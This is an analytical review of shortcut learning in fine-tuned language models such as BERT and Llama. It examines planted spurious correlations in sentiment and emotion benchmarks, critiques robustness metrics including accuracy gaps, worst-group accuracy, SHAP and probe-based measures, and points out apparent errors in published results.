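The table below gives the accuracy gap between the test set and the anti-test set for models trained at λ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, in that order. Causal rationalization (CR) is a robust training method meant to make a model predict the label only from the words responsible for it.

| Shortcut and data | BERT | Llama2-7b | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single term, Yelp | 0.270, 0.085, 0.028 | 0.046, 0.021, 0.007 | 0.107, 0.040, 0.022 |
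| Single term, Go Emotions | 0.712, 0.308, 0.055 | 0.489, 0.349, 0.113 | 0.277, 0.258, 0.034 |
| Synonym, Yelp | 0.187, 0.049, 0.019 | 0.076, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.083, 0.025, 0.008 |
| Synonym, Go Emotions | 0.408, 0.076, 0.030 | 0.118, 0.067, 0.032 | 0.162, 0.070, 0.058 |
| Category, Yelp | 0.269, 0.081, 0.049 | 0.074, 0.042, 0.024 | 0.086, 0.019, 0.010 |
| Category, Go Emotions | 0.578, 0.128, 0.053 | 0.020, 0.013, 0.014 | 0.246, 0.126, 0.048 |
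| Author, Yelp | 0.271, 0.116, 0.072 | 0.056, 0.037, 0.029 | 0.090, 0.045, 0.025 |
| Author, Go Emotions | 0.550, 0.363, 0.186 | 0.447, 0.287, 0.092 | 0.188, 0.086, 0.080 |
| Concept correlation, Beer | 0.217, 0.056, 0.025 | 0.024, −0.003, −0.003 | 0.103, 0.030, 0.005 |

BERT's gap always shrinks as the shortcut weakens, and it shrinks more between strengths 1 and 0.8 than between 0.8 and 0.6. The three sets of BERT results missing from the table follow the same pattern. At strengths 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the gaps for formal and casual register are 0.193, 0.096 and 0.041 on Yelp, and 0.588, 0.230 and 0.126 on Go Emotions. The gaps for concept occurrence are 0.124, 0.055 and 0.026.

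The pattern is less regular in the other models. On Go Emotions with the single term, CR hardly improves at 0.8 and then improves greatly at 0.6. Its gap varied little between training runs (a standard deviation of at most about 0.06), so this is probably a real exception. Llama2-7b also improves more in the second step there, but its standard deviation at λ = 0.8 is about 0.15, too large to tell much about the shape of the curve. Another steep drop, from 0.557 to 0.040 for Llama2-13b on Yelp with the single term, is weak evidence. The results show a division-by-zero error in place of the variance at both settings, which suggests that each figure comes from a single run.

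The October 2026 paper also has curves, averaged over six instruction-tuned models fine-tuned on the planted data. It uses AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random example of label 1 above a random example of label 0, so 0.5 is guessing. In one task, the models distinguish attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the shortcut is gender. When the models trained on the whole text as well as the label, AUROC with the shortcut reversed was 0.949 at *p* = 0.5, where there is no shortcut to learn, 0.878 at 0.75 and 0.271 at 0.95. AUROC again fell steeply near the top of the *p* scale, but on the maths task the two drops were almost equal (0.706, 0.380 and 0.062).

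These curves aren't directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because here the test data changes along with the training data. A model trained at *p* = 0.75 is tested on data in which 75% of the examples go against the shortcut. For a model trained at 0.95, the share is 95%, so part of the difference in score comes from the harder test.

### Do counterexamples explain the first step?

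On Yelp, when λ drops from 1 to 0.8, the best accuracy achievable from the word alone falls only slightly, from 40% to 36%, but BERT's gap falls by more than two thirds. Something other than the word's overall usefulness must explain the larger drop.

Counterexamples, training examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label, are the obvious candidate explanation. At λ = 1, no training review contradicts the rule that a review without "honestly" doesn't have five stars. At λ = 0.8, about 380 reviews do. Lowering λ to 0.6 adds about 380 more, but by then the rule has already failed. This fits the log-odds calculation, in which the change from 1 to 0.8 is infinite and the change from 0.8 to 0.6 is small.

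Concept correlation is the clearest case because it has no counterexamples at λ = 1. At λ = 0.8, up to 400 of the 2,000 training texts have an aroma rating that disagrees with the label, and Llama3-8b's gap falls from 0.278 to 0.001.

But counterexamples can't fully explain BERT's small accuracy gap at λ = 0.6, because one rule has none. One-star training reviews don't contain "honestly" at any λ, so the word always rules out one star. A perfect learner trained at λ = 0.6 would use this rule and get every one-star review in the anti-test set wrong, since they all contain the word. Those reviews make up a fifth of the set, so if the learner normally got at least half of them right, the rule alone would lower its accuracy by at least ten points. BERT's whole gap is 2.8 points, so it must be using the word much less than the training data would justify.

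Zhou and colleagues have more direct evidence from applying SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction, to 100 Yelp test reviews. At λ = 1, "honestly" contributed 1.579 towards five stars and −0.851 towards one star. At λ = 0.8, the figures were 0.533 and −0.231. The word's influence against one star fell by almost three quarters, though nothing in the training data justified weakening that association.

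BERT probably learns a general association between the word and high ratings, rather than a separate rule for each rating. Five-star reviews without the word would then weaken the whole association. Counterexamples would still be the cause, though in a less exact way than the mathematics suggests. Nobody has tested this explanation on the benchmark.

### Feature strength is something else

λ describes the data. It gives the synonym shortcut and the author shortcut exactly the same statistical link to the labels, and yet BERT's gaps on Go Emotions at λ = 0.8 are 0.076 and 0.363. Some of this difference may arise because Llama's rewriting made the emotions harder to recognise, which leaves a model with less to go on besides the style. But models may also simply find some features easier to learn than others.

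*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tunes RoBERTa on examples in which a surface feature and a linguistic one predict the label equally well, then checks which one the model adopted. It concludes that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the linguistic feature, but only with a great deal of data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily a model picks it up). It finds that a model may prefer the less predictive of two features if that feature is more available.

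Predictivity corresponds to shortcut strength as used here, and availability is close to feature strength. The two aren't entirely independent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the true label, so a fair comparison of features should hold that correlation fixed.

### Ranking 37 features

A 2026 study tested which features of a text Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, relies on when two features predict the label equally well. It used 37 features, each with two values. For example, a passage is in Spanish or English, and it contains code or only prose. Combining two features gives four kinds of passage. The researchers trained the model to distinguish two kinds that differ in both features, such as Spanish code and English prose, so that either feature predicted the label perfectly.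 They then tested it on the other two kinds, Spanish prose and English code, where the features predict different labels. In this example, the model classified the passages by language.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each passage for each feature separately. A simple program added features such as a planted word or capital letters. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 worked as grids. The researchers trained on both diagonals of each grid, giving 1,326 contests.

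The researchers measured each contest by the model's average log-odds in favour of one feature over the two held-out corners. They then gave each feature a score, similar to an Elo rating in chess, so that the difference between two scores matched the result of their contest as closely as possible. To test the scores, they recalculated them with one pair left out and predicted that pair's result. For fine-tuning, they predicted the winner correctly in 92.4% of pairs. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time.

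The researchers ran the same contests with probes, simple classifiers that read the label from the model's internal activations without changing the model. The scores predicted the winner in 96.5% of pairs, but the probe and fine-tuning rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63. A feature's strength for a probe depended mostly on how much it changed the passage's average activations. Fine-tuning picked up planted words and similar triggers, which some benchmarks rely on, much more readily than those averages would suggest.

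The language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. Intensifying a losing feature, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, moved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of the nearly tied contests but none of the lopsided ones.

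The ranking carried over to larger models and other model families. In a sample of 100 pairs, the small model's fine-tuning results had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with those of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. For probes, the correlations were 0.98 or 0.99. Feature strength does, however, depend on the training method.

The ranking of features had exceptions. Reversing which values went together sometimes changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, the model learned neither in roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs and gave the same answer to almost everything. The ranking held only partly when the researchers linked six features to six labels, so it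 may not fully apply to a five-star scale.

The researchers acknowledge that a person designed the experiments but AI tools carried out most of them, sometimes misreading instructions, and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They estimate a chance of around 80% that the overall story is right, and think at least one conclusion is probably wrong. They worry most about the generated passages, which were only spot-checked.

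### The number of counterexamples

The study also added counterexamples, which were passages from the two held-out corners labeled according to the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, what mattered was the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the training data. If this holds generally, measuring shortcut strength only as a percentage leaves out an important quantity. A shortcut that is 99% reliable has 10 counterexamples in a dataset of 1,000 texts and 10,000 in a dataset of a million, so a model trained on the larger dataset should be much less likely to rely on the shortcut.

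Adding more counterexamples didn't always help. When the researchers added an entire third corner to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the model classified the fourth corner correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the stronger feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, and the third corner made almost no difference when the competing feature was leetspeak.

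The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether the number of counterexamples matters. On Yelp, the word, synonym and category shortcuts have 9,500 training reviews, and the style shortcuts have 4,500. Lowering λ to 0.8 therefore creates about 380 five-star counterexamples for the first group and 180 for the second. BERT's gap falls to between a quarter and a third of its original size in the first group, and to between two fifths and a half in the second, as expected if the number matters. But Go Emotions has only 1,619 training texts, and BERT's gap falls further there than on Yelp, to 19% of its original size for synonyms and 22% for category. Style shortcuts also differ from inserted words in more than dataset size. Settling the question would require keeping λ fixed and changing only the amount of training data, which Zhou and colleagues did not do.

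## The robustness score

So far, the gap between the test score and the anti-test score has measured how much a model relies on a shortcut. This gap is simple to compute but easy to misread. A small gap can mean that the model ignores the shortcut or that it has learned nothing, and the size of a large gap depends partly on how the researchers planted the shortcut.

### Four scores and what they reward

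The gap (Δ) rewards a model for doing equally well on both sets, even if it does badly on both.

The anti-test score depends on both skill at the task and resistance to the shortcut, so a strong model that relies on the shortcut a little can score higher than a weak model that ignores it. The score on the original test set measures skill on texts without the planted feature.

To compute worst-group accuracy, researchers sort the texts by label and shortcut into groups such as "five-star reviews without the word". They then report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, so a model scores high only if it does well in every group.

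The table shows what five imaginary classifiers would score on Yelp reviews with "honestly" planted at full strength. The worst group is taken from the test and anti-test sets together.

| Classifier | Test | Original | Anti-test | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always answers three stars | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers five stars if the word is present, otherwise one | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
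| Reads perfectly, but never gives one or two stars with the word, or four or five without it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reads perfectly and ignores the word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two classifiers are useless, but they have the same gap as the perfect one, so the gap means little without the anti-test score.

On Yelp with the synonym shortcut, Llama2-13b has an accuracy gap of 0.096, about half of BERT's 0.187, but its anti-test accuracy is also lower, at 0.387 against 0.448. Its gap is smaller because its accuracy was already low on the test set, at 0.483. Some of its training runs probably failed, since the same model reaches 0.710 when the shortcut is a little weaker (λ = 0.8), and its gap at full strength has a standard deviation of about 0.095 between runs.

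Dividing the gap by the starting score doesn't solve the problem. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses a language model to add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to maths problems, then divides the loss in accuracy by the accuracy on the unaltered problems. On the Yelp synonyms, a similar calculation gives a relative loss of 20% for Llama2-13b and 29% for BERT, so the model that is right less often still scores better. *Correlation or Causation* therefore also requires high accuracy on both versions of the problems before it counts a model's reasoning as sound.

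### The original test set is not neutral

With "honestly" planted, BERT's accuracy on Yelp is 0.634 on the test set, 0.540 on the original texts and 0.364 on the anti-test set. Accuracy is therefore 27 points lower on the anti-test set than on the test set, but only about 9 points lower on the original texts. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) uses the second kind of difference and calls it the "robustness gap", so its figures are not comparable with the gaps of Zhou and colleagues.

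The original texts can also mislead a model. Training texts without "honestly" tend to have low ratings, and none of the original texts has the word inserted, so a classifier that uses only that word would give them all one star.

With the category and style shortcuts, a model might do worse on the original texts just because their form is unfamiliar, since every training text had an extra opening sentence or had been rewritten by Llama. For BERT, Zhou and colleagues report scores on the original texts only for the single-word and synonym shortcuts.

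Some of their original scores are also clearly wrong. BERT's accuracy on the original Go Emotions texts is 0.000 for two of the synonym models, but both score above 0.79 on the anti-test set, so the zeros probably stand for missing results. For Llama3-8b with the single word on Go Emotions, the original accuracies match the macro F1 scores to three decimals at all three values of λ, which suggests a copying error.

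### How large the gap can get

The gap cannot reach 1 for most of the shortcuts in the benchmark. To see why, let *a* be the share of *r*-star Yelp reviews that a model gets right when "honestly" is present, and *b* the share it gets right when the word is absent. An *r*-star review has the word with probability *q* = (*r* − 1)/4 in the test set and 1 − *q* in the anti-test set. The gap for reviews with this rating is therefore

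[*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*] − [(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*] = (2*q* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

The factor 2*q* − 1 is −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2, and 1 for one to five stars, respectively. The other factor, *a* − *b*, lies between −1 and 1, so the largest possible gap over all five ratings is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Three-star reviews contribute nothing because the word appears in them equally often in both sets, and two-star and four-star reviews can contribute only half as much as one-star and five-star reviews.

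The same limit applies to the synonym, category, register and author shortcuts on Yelp, which use the same probabilities. A classifier that uses only the shortcut reaches a gap of 0.4. To reach 0.6, it must also distinguish four-star reviews from five-star reviews and one-star reviews from two-star reviews, like the fourth classifier in the table.

On Go Emotions, the factors are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so the limit would be 2/3 if the four emotions were equally common. BERT's gap with the single word is 0.712, which is above that limit, so neutral and excitement must make up more than half of the test texts.

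The limit for concept correlation is 1, because a classifier that copied the aroma rating would classify every text correctly in the test set and none in the anti-test set.

Gaps for different shortcuts are therefore hard to compare directly. BERT's gap is 0.270 for the single word on Yelp and 0.217 for concept correlation on Beer, but these are 45% and 22% of the largest possible gap in each case.

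On Yelp, only Llama2-13b's accuracy gap of 0.557 with the single word is close to the limit of 0.6, and it seems to come from a single training run. The same model's accuracies are 0.727 on the test set and 0.176 on the original texts, which are incompatible. About half of the 10,000 test reviews have no word inserted, so they are the same as in the original set. A model that gets 1,760 original reviews right can get at most 1,760 of these right. Even if it got the other 5,000 right, its test accuracy would be at most 0.676.

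Zhou and colleagues deleted any natural uses of "honestly" before planting the word, so a few of the "unchanged" reviews may differ slightly, but probably not enough to explain the discrepancy. The gap of 0.557 is more likely an error than a sign of extreme reliance on the word.

### When accuracy and macro F1 disagree

The choice between accuracy and macro F1 can reverse the ranking of two models. On Yelp with the register shortcut, Llama3-8b looks more robust than BERT by accuracy (a gap of 0.086 against 0.193) but less robust by macro F1 (0.251 against 0.215).

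With the single word, Llama2-7b has an accuracy of 0.719 on the Yelp test set but a macro F1 of only 0.514. Accuracy and macro F1 shouldn't differ this much on Yelp, where all five ratings are equally common. BERT's scores on the same test set are close, with an accuracy of 0.634 and a macro F1 of 0.625.

Uneven mistakes across the ratings can't explain this. With five equally common ratings and an accuracy of 0.719, macro F1 can't fall below about 0.6, even if the model never predicts one of them and overuses the others.

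The ratio of the two scores is almost exactly 5/7. This would happen if the average covered seven classes instead of five and two of them had an F1 of zero. The *f1_score* function in the software library scikit-learn can produce such an average because, by default, it counts every label that occurs in either the true answers or the predictions. A label that occurs only in the predictions is never correct, so its F1 is 0.

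Suppose a Llama model answers "0" for one review and "6" for another. These two errors in 10,000 hardly change its accuracy, but its macro F1 is now an average over seven classes, two of which score zero. If the model got every other review right, its accuracy would be 0.9998 and its macro F1 would be 0.714.

This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Zhou and colleagues took the first character of each answer as the rating, and they describe no step that limits it to the digits 1 to 5. The ratio also varies between their Llama results, being about 0.59 for Llama2-13b with the category shortcut and almost 1 for Llama3-8b with the synonyms. We would expect such variation if some runs produced more kinds of invalid answer than others.

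If the explanation is right, the reversed ranking on the register shortcut is probably an artefact. BERT's output layer can give only the five ratings, so its scores are unaffected. On the anti-test set, Llama3-8b has a macro F1 of 0.395, which is again too low for five classes given its accuracy of 0.610. On the original texts, the two scores are nearly equal (0.664 and 0.665). Most of its macro F1 gap would then come from a few invalid answers, not from how formal or casual the language is.

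The problem is easy to fix because scikit-learn lets the user specify which labels to include. Until someone recalculates the scores, accuracy is the safer measure for the Llama models on Yelp, but the paper's main comparison of the Llama models uses macro F1 and reports accuracy only in the appendix.

On Go Emotions, macro F1 is more useful than accuracy because some emotions are more common than others. With the single word, BERT's gap is 0.712 by accuracy and 0.481 by macro F1.

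### Worst-group accuracy

Zhou and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, but it is a common score in other work on spurious correlations. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative*, used it with a style shortcut much like the ones in the Zhou benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in the style of either Generation Z or Shakespeare. In the training data, positive sentences were mostly in the Generation Z style and negative ones mostly in the Shakespeare style. In the test data, the styles were random. The two labels and two styles make four groups.

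When 90% of the training sentences followed the pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2, which chose the label that made the sentence most probable. Both models had an overall accuracy of about 0.90, so that score did not reveal the failure.

However, these figures can't all come from the same balanced test set. If each group makes up a quarter of the texts, a model that gets one group entirely wrong has an overall accuracy of at most 0.75. The overall figure probably comes from texts in which the style still matched the sentiment.

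Guessing doesn't earn a good worst-group accuracy, but the score doesn't show why a group is weak. On Yelp, a model that ignored the shortcut word "honestly" but recognised only half of the three-star reviews would have a worst-group accuracy of at most 0.5. Kasa and colleagues argue that a model that was simply bad at Shakespearean English would do badly on both Shakespearean groups, whereas a model that relies on the shortcut fails where style and sentiment conflict. The minimum would be low in both cases, so a reader needs the accuracy of every group to tell them apart.

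*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reports average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, another quantity called a "gap". It has the same weakness as Δ, since a model that guesses at random scores zero. The paper therefore calls a classifier robust only if this gap is small and the worst-group accuracy is high.

Worst-group accuracy may also rank methods inconsistently across benchmarks. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 training methods on eight benchmarks, most of them image datasets. The best method on a set of bird photographs was the second-worst on another image benchmark.

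They suspected that the benchmarks differ in how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. To measure this, they trained one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on the rare groups, then calculated *K*, the logarithm of how much more probable the second model makes the correct labels in the worst group than the first does. A high *K* means the spurious correlation accounts for a large part of the difficulty. Benchmarks with similar values of *K* should rank methods similarly.

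Of the two text benchmarks, the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments passed this test reasonably well, with a *K* of 1.00. MNLI failed, with a *K* of −0.15, so giving rare groups extra weight didn't help with the worst group. How well MNLI agreed with other benchmarks was also almost unrelated to how similar their *K* values were to its own. A method's worst-group accuracy on MNLI is therefore poor evidence of how well it resists spurious correlations in general.

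### Scores from inside the model

All of these scores compare predictions with correct labels. Other measures try to find out how much the shortcut contributes to each prediction.

SHAP divides a model's output for one text among the text's tokens by estimating how the output changes as tokens are added or removed in many combinations. In BERT trained on Yelp at λ = 1, "honestly" contributed 1.579 towards five stars, while the other tokens contributed −0.007 each on average.

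For inserted words, the SHAP results closely match the accuracy gap. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.8, the contribution of "honestly" fell by 66% and BERT's accuracy gap fell by 69%. For the synonyms, the contribution fell by 76% and the gap by 74%.

The SHAP values and the gap no longer agree for the category shortcut. BERT's gap there is 0.269, almost the same as for the single word, but a country's name contributes only 0.193 towards five stars and a city's name −0.111. When λ drops to 0.8, the difference between country and city shrinks by about a third, while the gap shrinks by 70%. This is possibly because the model responds to the whole opening sentence, so SHAP divides the contribution among several tokens. SHAP values are thus better for following one shortcut as it weakens than for comparing different shortcuts.

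Ravuru and Srivastava use a more direct method and edit the feature out of the text. They conclude that the model uses the feature only if the average probability of the associated label falls by more than a set amount and a paired significance test confirms the fall. The results can be ambiguous because, by default, they remove all the suspect features in a text together, so another feature may have caused part of the fall. A planted word avoids this problem because deleting it changes nothing else.

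Singh's measure is based on the model's internal representations. He fine-tuned the small language models Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B on film reviews with one of two planted shortcuts. The first put negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the second put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. He also used a natural shortcut in MNLI, the share of words in the second sentence that occur in the first.

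At regular points in training, he fitted two linear probes to each layer of the model, one to predict the label and one to predict the shortcut. Each probe has a vector of weights, which is a direction in the layer's representation space. His measure, called Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement (CDRE), is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions:

CDRE = |**w**_label · **w**_shortcut| / (‖**w**_label‖ ‖**w**_shortcut‖).

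It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model can represent a shortcut without using it, and that the shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the direction the model uses for the task.

The results for the capitals shortcut fit this idea. When 99% of the training reviews had the shortcut, Llama's accuracy on clean reviews was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut, and CDRE was high in the deeper layers. For the speaker prefix, CDRE was low even though the probes could detect the shortcut almost perfectly. Singh takes this as evidence that alignment matters more than whether the information is present.

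His own figures make this doubtful. Llama's gap at the 99% level was 30 points for the speaker prefix and only 15 for word overlap, although he treats the prefix as relatively harmless. In the text, he reports a final CDRE of 0.0072 for the prefix in Llama, but his plots show roughly 0.1 to 0.15, about the same as for word overlap. The numbers may come from different runs, but the plotted values don't distinguish the harmful shortcut from the relatively harmless one. He plots CDRE only for the 99% level, so the plots don't show whether it rises as the shortcut gets stronger.

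The probes are another weak point. For the film reviews, Singh fitted them on only 100 examples, in representations with more than a thousand dimensions. Many directions would separate so few examples, and the cosine depends on which one the fitting procedure happens to find. For now, CDRE can't replace a test with the shortcut reversed.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which zero is the best possible score. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

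In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) found that better-calibrated models often relied more on shortcuts, so good calibration may not mean a model is trustworthy. They fine-tuned five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification datasets with no planted features. On a grammar task, BERT had the lowest calibration error (0.11) but relied on shortcuts for 67% of its predictions, more than any other model.

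The pattern has clear exceptions. On a question classification task, BERT again relied on shortcuts the most (97%), but it had by far the worst calibration error (0.39). The paper's definition of a shortcut is also very broad, covering any influential word that is strongly associated with the predicted label. One of its examples is "awesome" in a positive review, which most people would consider good evidence.

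A classifier can rely entirely on a planted shortcut and still be perfectly calibrated on the test set. At λ = 1, 40% of the Yelp reviews with "honestly" have five stars, and 40% of those without it have one star. A classifier that predicts five stars when the word appears and one star otherwise, always with 40% confidence, is right 40% of the time on the test set, so its calibration error is zero. On the anti-test set, its confidence is still 40% but it is never right, so the error is 0.4.

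## Reliance in models fine-tuned on planted data

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (2018) and three models from the Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) families on all seven shortcut types at full strength (λ = 1). These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the results still matter because most later studies plant only one or two shortcut types.

### BERT and Llama at full strength

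Each cell of the table gives accuracy on the test set and then on the anti-test set. Starred cells are macro F1 scores instead.

| Shortcut and data | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single term, Yelp | 0.634, 0.364 | 0.719, 0.673 | 0.727, 0.169 | 0.726, 0.670 |
| Synonym, Yelp | 0.635, 0.448 | 0.705, 0.628 | 0.483, 0.387 | 0.702, 0.691 |
| Category, Yelp | 0.650, 0.381 | 0.719, 0.645 | 0.726, 0.648 | 0.713, 0.692 |
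| Register, Yelp | 0.608, 0.415 | 0.648, 0.618* | 0.703, 0.610 | 0.695, 0.610 |
| Author, Yelp | 0.604, 0.333 | 0.626, 0.572* | 0.674, 0.568 | 0.655, 0.556 |
| Single term, Go Emotions | 0.914, 0.203 | 0.868, 0.379 | 0.761, 0.553 | 0.839, 0.493 |
| Synonym, Go Emotions | 0.910, 0.502 | 0.783, 0.664 | 0.849, 0.822 | 0.881, 0.611 |
| Category, Go Emotions | 0.915, 0.337 | 0.848, 0.828 | 0.840, 0.832 | 0.881, 0.873 |
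| Register, Go Emotions | 0.891, 0.302 | 0.707, 0.348* | 0.869, 0.392 | 0.884, 0.452 |
| Author, Go Emotions | 0.737, 0.187 | 0.573, 0.259* | 0.650, 0.296 | 0.748, 0.176 |
| Concept occurrence, Beer | 0.788, 0.664 | 0.739, 0.729* | 0.788, 0.770 | 0.789, 0.770 |
| Concept correlation, Beer | 0.912, 0.695 | 0.803, 0.779 | 0.800, 0.709 | 0.779, 0.501 |

Every shortcut type misleads BERT. It loses the least, 12 points, when the added passage switches between aroma and appearance, and the most, 71 points, when the shortcut is the word "honestly" on Go Emotions. With that shortcut and with author style, its accuracy on the reversed emotion data is below the 25% expected from guessing among four labels.

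On Yelp, the Llama models lose between 1 and 11 points, excluding two odd results for Llama2-13b, while BERT loses 19 to 27. On Go Emotions, the Llama models can lose as much as BERT does. When the author style is reversed, Llama3-8b falls from 0.748 to 0.176.

Differences between the datasets could explain this. Yelp reviews are fairly long and usually contain several signs of the rating, and there are 9,500 of them to learn from. Go Emotions has 1,619 comments. These are short, so one inserted word is a larger part of the text, and the emotion may depend on a single phrase.

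Place names are the exception on Go Emotions. BERT loses 58 points when countries and cities swap roles, but no Llama model loses more than 2. Llama is unlikely to have trouble telling a country from a city, since BERT can do it. Insufficient training doesn't explain the gap either, because the Llama models learned the planted correlations for "honestly" and both kinds of style with the same training settings.

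The Llama models may have learned that the opening sentence, "I wrote this review in ...", is irrelevant to emotion. They may also have memorised the 210 training names one by one, from about eight texts per name. A model that had memorised them would look robust on this test, because the test data use only new names. Running the anti-test with the training names would show whether the models had done this.

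Part of Llama3-8b's 57-point fall in accuracy, from 0.748 to 0.176, probably comes from the quality of the rewrites. The model was trained only on imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway, but its accuracy on the original comments is 0.840, so it did learn to recognise the emotions. It does worse on the rewrites even when the style agrees with the label, so the rewriting seems to have removed some of the emotional content. With less of that content available, a model is more likely to rely on style. The register shortcut doesn't have this problem. Llama3-8b scores 0.874 on the original comments and 0.884 on the rewritten ones, and it still loses 43 points when the registers are reversed.

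### Does a larger model resist better?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not ensure robustness, but the most striking number supporting this should be discarded. With the single planted word on Yelp, Llama2-13b falls from 0.727 to 0.169, while the 7-billion-parameter version loses less than 5 points.

This result comes from a single run whose test accuracy is incompatible with its accuracy on the unmodified reviews. Its accuracy on the unmodified reviews was 0.176, below the 0.20 expected from guessing, and its macro F1 was almost the same, at 0.167. A model that had come to depend on "honestly" would give low ratings to nearly all reviews without the word, and its macro F1 would then be far below its accuracy (0.07 against 0.20 if it always answered one star). Scores this close suggest that the answers were spread over all five ratings and mostly didn't match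 the reviews. A mix-up between predictions and labels would produce something like this, though only the original files could confirm that one occurred.

The synonym result for the same model isn't much better, because some of the training runs behind it probably failed.

The claim still holds without these two rows, and Zhou and colleagues give a different example, style on Yelp. With author style, Llama2-13b has an accuracy gap of 0.106 and Llama2-7b has a gap of 0.056. The standard deviations between runs are below about 0.02, so the larger model is probably a little more sensitive to style here.

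On Go Emotions, the 13b model has a smaller gap than the 7b model for the single word (0.207 against 0.489) and for author style (0.354 against 0.447). But the standard deviation of the 13b model's gap is about 0.25 in both cases, so these results provide very little evidence about the effect of size. Overall, the comparison shows no consistent benefit from doubling the parameters, though it doesn't show that bigger models are worse.

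Llama3-8b has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, but its gap for author style on Go Emotions is no smaller (0.572 against 0.550). For concept correlation, its gap is 0.278 and BERT's is 0.217, but Llama's standard deviation of 0.13 makes it uncertain which model's gap is larger.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better pretrained model may be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts because it detects subtle features better. Consistent with this, Llama3-8b is more sensitive to author style than Llama2-7b on both datasets. But with the synonyms on Yelp, Llama3-8b loses only 1 point, while Llama2-7b loses nearly 8.

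Models of similar size can also differ in the shortcuts they use. Ravuru and Srivastava studied natural shortcuts in MNLI and found that RoBERTa did not use the surface patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Both are "base" models with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters, so size does not explain the difference, which most likely comes from pretraining.

### The role of counterexamples

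*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) gives a reason why better pretraining might not help at λ = 1. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues tested models on natural language inference and paraphrase identification. They found that pretrained models were robust because they generalised from a small number of counterexamples, which they called minority examples. When these were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

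The concept correlation results from the Zhou benchmark mostly agree with this. At λ = 1 there are no counterexamples, and Llama3-8b does no better than BERT. At λ = 0.8, all three Llama models have gaps within half a point of zero, while BERT's gap is 5.6 points. The more heavily pretrained models seem to learn more from the same few hundred counterexamples.

Llama2-7b is an exception, since it loses only 2.4 points at λ = 1, with no counterexamples. This may be because the Llama models, unlike BERT, receive a written instruction with each text. An instruction that mentions the palate would indicate which part of the text to assess. But Llama3-8b would have received the same instruction and benefited little from it.

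### What else differs between BERT and Llama

The instruction is one of several differences that make it hard to attribute Llama's smaller gaps to size.

Zhou and colleagues updated all of BERT's parameters but fine-tuned the Llama models with QLoRA, a cheaper method. QLoRA stores the pretrained parameters in a compressed form, with 4 bits per number, and leaves them unchanged. All the learning happens in an adapter, a small set of new parameters. For a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *d* columns, the fine-tuned model uses

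*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*,

where *B* is a *d* × *r* matrix, *A* is an *r* × *d* matrix, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only *A* and *B*. The number *r* is called the rank. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 64, the adapter has about 524,000 parameters, or 3% of the 16.8 million in *W*. LoRA, which the next experiments use, is the same method without the compression.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was 0.00002 for BERT. For Llama it was 25 times as high on Yelp (0.0005) and 100 times as high on the other two datasets (0.002). The Yelp value isn't among those the paper lists for its learning rate search. Adapters usually need higher rates, but the two kinds of model were still trained very differently. Training on the emotion data also took 15 passes for BERT and 4 for Llama.

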